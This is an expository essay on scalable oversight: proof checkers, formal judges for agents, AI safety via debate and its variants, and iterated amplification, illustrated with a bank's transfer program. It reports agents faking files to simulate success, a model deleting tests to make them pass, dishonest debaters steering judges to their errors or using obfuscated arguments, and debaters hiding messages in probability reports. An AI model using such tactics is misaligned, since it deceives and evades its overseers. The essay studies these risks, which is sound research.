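Similar gaps appear in OpenAI's collection. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code that compiled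 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the code proved the conjecture.

A self-audit by the small website Artificial Wasteland found the same thing. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the Lean files behind the site's pages, but 13 statements on those pages claimed more than the files proved.

An expert can usually tell whether a Lean statement matches the intended theorem, but some statements are very long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main mathematical library. The company Axiom has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. It thinks by far the best evidence that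 the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false. This argument is sensible but coherentist, because it justifies the definitions by how well they fit with the proof.

Even when the statement is right, a checked proof may not show that the argument people read is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot instead returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

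Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma of the written paper, a bound on a function's first m derivatives uses m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The theorem in Lean is correct, but anyone who wants to use the written lemma elsewhere has to check it separately.

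They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This claim is about the worst case, and people can often settle what a particular sentence means by asking its author.

### FormalJudge and the translation into logic

Most of what people ask AI systems to do is not mathematics. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to bring formal checking to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. Their system works in four steps:

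1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions about what the agent did.
2. Ordinary code reads off structured data such as prices, and a language model answers the remaining questions from the record of the agent's actions.
3. The system writes the requirements as logical formulas in Dafny, a language for verifying programs.
4. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether the facts satisfy the formulas.

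They illustrate this with a trip to Paris. The user has a budget of $800 and adds the condition "If flying, hotel must start on arrival day." The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver finds that the plan is within budget but violates the date condition by one day, a mismatch that a language model might have overlooked.

However, the formula in this example requires only that the hotel booking start on or after the day of arrival. A booking from 18 March would pass, and the user would have nowhere to sleep for two nights. The solver would apply the formula correctly. The mistake is in the translation from English, and nothing in the four steps compares the formula with the original sentence.

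Zhou and colleagues describe formal verification as a way to avoid using unreliable models to supervise unreliable models. It does remove one source of error, since the solver will not drop a condition or make an arithmetic mistake. It also excludes the agent's explanations, so an agent cannot use them to win a favourable verdict. But a model still decides what to check and answers some of the factual questions, and a misleading record could fool that model.

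FormalJudge was scored against a majority vote among three leading models, each of which judged every case three times. By that standard, it improved on ordinary model judges by an average of 16.6% across three benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. One of the three voting models, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main comparison. So the experiment shows that FormalJudge agrees with an expensive panel of models more often than ordinary model judges do. It doesn't show whether the panel was right, and FormalJudge could not determine that.

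### An observed outcome

The bank could also run the program. If £40 then disappears from an account, the loss doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But the loss isn't a claim about the program, which puts it on the side of Sellars's dilemma where the signal has no content. A clerk may have typed the wrong amount, or another bank may have sent a payment late. Somebody has to rule out these explanations before the loss counts against the code, and that takes other beliefs about how the bank works.

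Success is harder to interpret than failure. Suppose testers run 3,000 transfers, chosen at random from the kinds the bank handles, and every one is correct. If the program fails on a proportion p of transfers, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to about 5% when p is 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 transfers. At 50,000 transfers a day, that could still mean up to 50 errors. The calculation also assumes that future transfers resemble the test, so it cannot rule out a fault that appears only on 29 February.

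A proof can cover every date and every amount, but outcomes can reveal failures that nobody thought to rule out. A program that always pays the wrong customer can satisfy a theorem about total balances, but customers would complain on the first day it ran.

Somebody also has to observe the outcome. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that could not complete a task created fake files and simulated success. An agent's report that all the tests passed is another verdict, so the bank has to run the tests itself. The same is true of proofs. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author could not compile the code on an ordinary machine and declined to make any claims about it. The code did compile after Anthropic provided temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but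 few people could repeat that check at home.

Some outcomes also come too late or depend on luck. The bank may not know for 25 years whether a mortgage was a good decision, and a sensible loan can still go unpaid because the borrower fell ill.

### A written principle

A developer could instead write down what it wants and treat the text as final. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, could serve this purpose. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI organised it around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

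Such a text has content, so we can ask what justifies it. Some principles are justified just because somebody with the authority to decide has chosen them. A bank doesn't need evidence that its refund policy is true, and nobody can object that the bank has misidentified its own policy, though they can object that the policy is unfair. Applying a principle to a case is more difficult.

Lewis Carroll described a version of this regress in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, then Z must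 be true, and so on without end. Most philosophers conclude that adding a rule of inference as another premise is no substitute for applying it, and at some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion.

Wittgenstein's version, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), concerns what a rule requires. A pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain the rule more fully, but the pupil might understand the explanation in an equally strange way. If every rule needed an interpretation, each interpretation would need another.

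A user might tell a coding model to make the failing tests pass, which the model could do by repairing the program or by deleting the tests. Under the Model Spec, a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what the user values, so someone has to decide whether this is an ordinary case. If OpenAI added a rule against deleting tests, someone would still have to decide whether it covers rewriting a test that was itself wrong.

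OpenAI seems to accept that more text will not solve this. It removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. In a similar spirit, Wittgenstein thought that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases. If so, a written principle ends the regress only among those who already apply it in much the same way. To find out whether a model applies it that way, people have to judge its behaviour in particular cases.

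The Tortoise's regress is less of a problem for a proof checker, because the checker applies its rules of inference as operations and doesn't need them as premises. Wittgenstein's problem is harder to avoid. When Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, de Moura blamed a bug in the implementation, not a fault in Lean's underlying theory. He could make that distinction only because he and his colleagues understood the rules independently of what the program did.

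### What each candidate leaves unjudged

The bank could use all four candidates, and they would leave different things open:

| Candidate | What it can settle for the bank | What it leaves unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| A human's considered judgement | Whether a short piece of code is right, and what the bank wants | Whether the reviewer's sense of good code suits code by this model |
| A proof checker | Whether a stated property holds for every input | Whether the property is the one the bank meant |
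| An observed outcome | What happened in the cases that someone ran | Other cases, and what caused the result |
| A written principle | What the bank has decided to aim for | What the principle requires in a new case |

These gaps overlap only partly, so combining the candidates is stronger than relying on any one of them. A proof covers inputs that nobody tested, and a trial run can expose a property that nobody thought to state. But proofs, outcomes and principles all need a person, or a model that a person trusts, to connect them with what the bank wants. Human judgement is therefore hard to remove from the foundation, although people may have much less to judge. A one-line theorem about account balances is far easier to read than 10,000 lines of code. A human verdict on such a theorem could plausibly be basic, provided that someone can find one short enough to read and strong enough to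 matter.

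## Debate: narrowing a dispute until a human can settle it

A reviewer who can correctly judge any ten lines of the bank's program still has to know which ten to read. In debate, a second AI system chooses the lines and earns a reward for pointing her to a flaw.

### The moves and the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game as follows:

1. Two AI agents receive a question.
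2. Each agent states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. Whatever one agent wins, the other loses.

In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

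The complete case for Bali would be a tree of every point, every reply to it, and every reply to those. The judge sees only one path through the tree, which can be enough because each agent picks the branch that damages the other most. If Bali had a fatal weakness on some other branch, Alice would have chosen that branch. An agent that abandons its line of argument for a new one loses, so neither can escape by changing the subject. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur at Go who watches two professionals play a single game. She can count the score even though she can't evaluate their moves, and the winner is probably the better player.

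The proposal depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". "AI safety via debate" treats this as an empirical question whose answer might differ between settings.

### What the PSPACE theorem says and assumes

Suppose Alice claims there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. To defend this, she has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. There are 95 below 500, so if she gets that right, she must claim 74 above it, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, perhaps 917. The judge, who until then has only had to check that Alice's counts add up, divides 917 by 7, gets 131, and rules against her.

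Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win on question q when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. With polynomially many statements, the game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, H could answer only questions it can solve in polynomial time.

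The theorem assumes that the agents play optimally, with unlimited computing power to find a winning reply whenever one exists, and that the judge applies H without error. No real model or person meets these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy.

### Where the judge's verdict comes in

Suppose an inventor shows a manager a box that he says will produce electricity forever. He plugs in a lamp, it lights, and she is impressed. An engineer knows that perpetual motion is impossible, but the manager has never studied physics. In a debate, the engineer can break the argument against the box into three claims: energy is never created, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no endless supply of energy inside it. The inventor has to dispute one of these. If he disputes the first, the engineer can give a consequence of it, such as that a falling weight driving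 a generator never produces enough electricity to lift the weight back to where it started. If the inventor denies this too, the manager can test it herself with a weight and a generator.

She then has a verdict on the box, although she still doesn't know why perpetual motion is impossible. Nobody asks for another evaluator to confirm that the weight stayed down. Her verdict on the experiment is basic, and the debate's result depends on it. Debate is therefore a foundationalist design. Sam Bowman, in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the hope in similar terms, as "grounding out to a context in which the human fully understood" why an answer is correct.

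This also gives debate an answer to Sextus, who asked why anyone who stops at an assumption shouldn't simply assume the conclusion. The manager can't see whether energy is conserved, so the debate stops at something she can see, which is whether a weight rises.

One experiment with a weight does not establish a law of physics, however. The manager would need concepts she lacks, such as potential energy and entropy, to get from a few experiments to a claim about all possible machines. In debate, she does not have to judge that step. She accepts it because the inventor could have disputed it and chose to dispute something else. She therefore judges only the leaf herself, and her evidence for the steps above it is that the opponent did not dispute them. This is good evidence when the opponent is able to spot a bad step and wants to win, but much weaker if both debaters are copies of one model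 with the same blind spot.

### One wrong leaf in 1,024

Splitting the bank's program in half ten times gives 1,024 pieces of about ten lines each. Suppose the program is sound, and a human judge is right about each piece with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that she is right about all 1,024 is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.36, so there is about a 64% chance that she would judge at least one sound piece faulty. A dishonest challenger who knows which piece that is can win by disputing the half that contains it at each of the ten splits.

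The same judge errs on only one in 1,000 pieces picked at random. That average is a good guide to her work when nobody chooses what she sees, but in a debate the agents choose, so the worst error an agent can steer her to matters instead. A dishonest defender can also exploit her errors by hiding a fault in the kind of code she wrongly passes.

Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges. If three judges err independently, the majority is wrong on about three pieces in a million, and the chance that it judges every piece correctly rises to 99.7%. But programmers who learned from the same textbooks may all misread the same line, and then extra votes do not help. Irving and colleagues also worry that people may believe what they want to believe. They argue that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which debate works well, but leave open whether people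 are above it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found many dishonest tricks and changed the rules to stop them. For example, debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning suited them. The remedy, called cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

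Researchers found no way to stop a trick they call the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors by picking a suitable number X and arguing that there are none below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, it could factor the number by repeating the split, but factoring it is far too hard. The dishonest debater can likewise answer the honest argument by insisting that some step in it must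 be wrong.

In this case a judge might notice that finding factors is much harder than checking a primality test. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, but they could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would be true if the dishonest answer were right and otherwise has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds the debater has probably made several false claims without knowing which they are.

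Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments already had about 20 or 30 steps, with large parts still missing. To favour the honest side at the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

The judge might be right about every leaf in such a debate, but this doesn't help because nobody can show her the leaf that matters. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish only what can be verified with that power. Its reach falls from PSPACE to the class MA, which contains the questions that a single prover can settle by handing over a proof for a quick randomised check, so a second debater no longer extends the range of questions. An expert's well-founded intuition often falls outside this range, because the expert may have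 good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could follow.

### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate that prevents obfuscation by making the defender write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger can then go through the steps and point to a bad one. Both debaters need only a polynomial amount of computation, and the honest one wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. For a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, a person would still read only a few sentences.

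They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step and whose answers count as correct. They need two debaters because the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when a computation can consult an oracle. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the verifier asks a real person. When the system is in use, nobody asks a person, and the defender's answer stands unless the challenger objects.

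One version of the protocol allows people to answer inconsistently, as long as each question has a fixed probability of a "yes". It also requires that if those probabilities shift by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements is constant but can be large. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the figures used in its proof. With those figures and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers. Proofs of this kind often use larger numbers than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

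The defender bears the greater burden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the form of an argument that people can check may be too long for any AI system to produce, even when another AI system could check a short form. The bank's model would have to document every line so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

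Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims step by step, but no longer expect the challenger to find the flaw. A round works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability to each possible combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
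4. The next round is about that subclaim. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted.
5. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give a 0% chance that all ten are true. If Alice picks one at random, it will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she uses the same tactic within that subclaim, he will be off by about one point, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

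A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument with ten true subclaims, being only slightly wrong about each part but badly wrong about the conclusion. To rule this out, the decomposition must be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because the errors might all happen on different occasions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that true claims can win. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat it when it is false, but the protocol may also reject it when it is true.

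The human oracle is again correct by definition and is now needed only in the last round. The guarantee is that honest answers earn Alice more on average over many questions, though she may still win on a particular question with a false answer. Bob also needs a great deal of computing power. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 8 to the power of the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but its method of constructing one requires the right answers, so nobody could use it and training would have to find such a strategy another way. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

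### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability a rule of the debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob may then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate next.

In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support some modelling assumption, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. If the majority does not support it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she counted as support, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. The sensitivity, ρ, is 4. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

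Suppose a claim goes through three levels like this, each with 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of 4. There are 970,299 leaves, but Bob has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a lie in any one debate. After 300 debates, each ending in one human verdict, he will have caught it with a probability of about 99%, without ever needing to know where it is.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question separately, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. When the best available decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries.

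For the bank's program, the result means that a challenger that doesn't know where the fault is must check essentially every leaf. "No part of this program can corrupt an account" is true only if it is true of both halves, so the sensitivity at each split is 2. Ten splits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is the number of leaves. A challenger that can spot the faulty line can still lead the judge straight to it.

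The bank could look for less fragile evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model defending its code should supply enough tests that its case does not depend on any one of them. Those tests would support the claim that the program rarely fails, but not the claim that it never fails on 29 February. For arguments that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, they suggest using Lean and keeping debate for less exact claims.

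### Checking a single prover

If debate relies so heavily on stability, a second debater may not always be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which has reason to be truthful. They construct proofs in which one untrusted model convinces a verifier that can query a human oracle only a few times.

Chen and colleagues mainly require the computation to be robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same if any small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The prover commits to all the answers, and the verifier then checks a random few. If at least 5% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false conclusion, 60 random checks have a less than 5% chance of missing all the wrong ones. For computations that aren't robust, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method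 works in general, since the verifier would have to check every answer.

The conditions in the two papers are closely related but not identical, and Li and colleagues regard the two frameworks as incomparable. In both, though, random sampling is enough to catch a lie. Debate was originally attractive because the opponent would know where the flaw was, but these guarantees don't depend on such an opponent.

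### When the human at the leaf is wrong

None of these protocols solves the problem of the 1,024 leaves. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob chooses which subclaim to debate, so a dishonest Bob could lead every debate to the one leaf where the human errs. Their theorem rules this out only because it assumes the oracle's answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will address.

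Assuming the human oracle is right makes sense when the question is what the bank's directors want, but the human can be wrong about whether a function rounds correctly.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop the assumption. In their model, a person questions a single AI system, accepts its claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one check fails. The person may make a mistake on any check. Adding checks therefore makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

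This trade-off is severe when a single fault is hidden among 1,024 pieces. A person who checks pieces at random needs about 3,070 checks to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. If she wrongly fails one sound piece in 1,000, a sound program has only about a 5% chance of passing that many checks. An opponent who knows where the fault is could avoid both problems by taking her straight to it, so debate's advantage depends heavily on whether real debaters can find the faults.

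Zhang and colleagues show that breaking a review into smaller checks can help if each check becomes easy enough to offset the larger number of checks. Their experiments used a language model instead of a person, so they do not show how reliable people would be.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even when the right side wins, it may have many ways to do so. A debater could truthfully defend the bank's program while choosing examples that leave the reviewer with a high opinion of a particular supplier. Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the 2023 protocol, where the defender reports a probability at each step and the challenger can win only by showing that a report is off by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, a defender could report slightly high to convey one hidden message or slightly low to convey another, and still win.

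Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the challenger also look for errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This restricts the channel they studied but leaves others open, such as the choice of which true facts to mention. The human's verdict at the leaf can therefore support the answer well without giving any assurance about what else the debate has led her to believe.

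### Experiments with weak judges

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels, and two agents, one of them lying about the digit, took turns revealing them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them.

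Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much larger test with language models that are now several generations old. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models, three of them weaker, acted as judges. The test used nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it.

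Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions where everyone had the same information, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

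The results were more encouraging when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. If it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultancy, though they were somewhat less accurate in a debate when it chose correctly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger benefits with newer models and a different format. A strong model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, both argue their case, and a weaker judge marks the solution right or wrong. Neither debater has to defend a view it does not hold. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The checking rates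 in the table are the share of a sample of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score, debate against consultancy | Judge's checking rate, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% to 91% |
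| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% to 53% |

In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference between the pairs. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

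The second condition bears on whether a judge's verdict is basic, because a judge that merely repeats the critic has passed the question to another evaluator. In the successful pairs, the judges' scores came within three points of the critics', so the critic's ability seems to have determined the judges' scores, even though the judges were checking.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking an independent critic to look at a solution once, but little evidence about narrowing a dispute over many rounds. Both studies also used models not trained to win debates. Barnes and Christiano did have people narrow disputes step by step, with a strong incentive to win, which is how they came across obfuscated arguments.

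## Recursive decomposition: building a large answer from small trusted ones

A debate takes the judge down one path through a tree of questions. Recursive decomposition answers every question in the tree, combining the answers from the leaves upwards. This avoids having to find the one leaf that matters, but it requires someone to choose every split. The tree soon becomes too large for people to work through, so the main proposals train a model to do most of the work.

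### One round of amplification and distillation

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method they call iterated amplification. At the bank, one round would go like this:

1. A reviewer receives a question, such as "Can transfers change the total of all balances?"
2. She asks a smaller question, such as "Does this function add exactly what it subtracts?", and a copy of the current model answers it.
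3. She asks more questions in the light of the answers, up to a fixed number.
4. She combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
5. The developers train the model to give that answer when it sees only the original question.

Steps 1 to 4 are the amplification, because the reviewer and several copies of the model can together do more than the model can alone. Step 5 is the distillation. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) describes the resulting model as much faster than the team it imitates and slightly less competent. In the next round, the reviewer works with the improved model and can take on harder questions. The method makes progress as long as each amplification adds more competence than the following distillation loses.

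At first, the model answers at random, so the reviewer can answer only simple questions, without its help. The model learns to copy those answers, which lets her answer slightly harder questions, and so on. Since people are slow, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which questions she would ask and how she would combine the answers. This second model then produces the training data in her place.

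The experiments used five puzzles. In one, the model is given the effect of a single shuffle on up to 64 items and must find where an item ends up after many repetitions of that shuffle. To find where an item is after 20 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 10, then ask where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the rule that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples.

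### Helping people to evaluate

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with people who rate an agent's work. A reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. When the next agent's work is too hard for people to rate, the previous agent helps them. For a fantasy novel, for example, helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing the novel, so people can train the helpers first.

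The method assumes that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. The bank's question of whether its program is sound is one of these. They suggest that the assumption still holds if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. But Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments shows that a long explanation can also be very hard to evaluate.

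### Leaves and joins

Both methods treat two kinds of verdict as basic. One is the answer to a leaf question, such as whether a ten-line function rounds correctly. The other is the judgement that a split covers the whole question and that the answers combine correctly. A leaf is small enough that a human verdict on it is a plausible stopping point, but this is not obviously true of a split.

Suppose the reviewer splits the question about balances into one question for each function, and every function is correct. Two transfers then leave the same account at the same moment. Each reads a balance of £100, sends £80 and writes back a balance of £20. The recipients have gained £160 and the sender has lost only £80, so the total has risen by £80. The reviewer could study each function at length and still miss the fault, because none of her questions covers overlapping transfers.

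Leike and colleagues say that a decomposition must be exhaustive, because a new agent might do anything with an aspect of the task that nobody assesses. They hope that one agent can propose a decomposition while another looks for omissions. That adds two more evaluators, and people still need a reason to believe the second one when it finds nothing missing. They also suggest judging decompositions by real-world outcomes.

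In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of verdict were right by design. The puzzles had "primitive questions", whose correct answers were supplied immediately, and the researchers themselves wrote the rules for splitting questions. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

One of those rules is circular, but harmlessly so. To find the first step on the shortest route from x to y, it queries the model with that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks that both candidates are neighbours of x. If they are, it keeps the one that is closer to y according to the model. The rule can still improve the answer because the random neighbours and the primitive questions add information from outside the circle.

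Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that either kind of verdict can be taken for granted in AI safety research. Their example is the question of whether a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. One piece of this question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is. That piece is much smaller, but experts might disagree about it almost as much. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard whether this is so as an open question.

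They also think existing methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are related. Suppose ten papers each find no sign of scheming, and each had a 50% chance of finding none even if the model were scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and would find nothing whenever it is false, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 10%. A reviewer who judged every paper correctly but treated their errors as independent could therefore underestimate that chance by a factor of about 100.

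### An endless tree of consultants

Christiano also describes an ideal version of the tree, called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, without limit. Harth explains that repeated amplification and distillation approximate this tree if each model imitates its team well.

HCH looks infinitist, since any answer may depend on further answers and the tree of answers never ends. A comment under Paul Christiano's post on HCH points out that each level requires another round of training, so building the whole tree would take infinitely many rounds.

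The tree produces an answer only when some copy works out a small question by herself and others see how to combine such answers. If every copy simply passed her question to another, the tree would never produce an answer, much as the endless chain of borrowers never explains where Anne's sugar came from. Harth imagines the smallest questions as ones that smart people can answer in 15 minutes. All the justification for the tree's answers therefore comes from one person's short-term judgement, used at every node, and not from the tree's endless depth.

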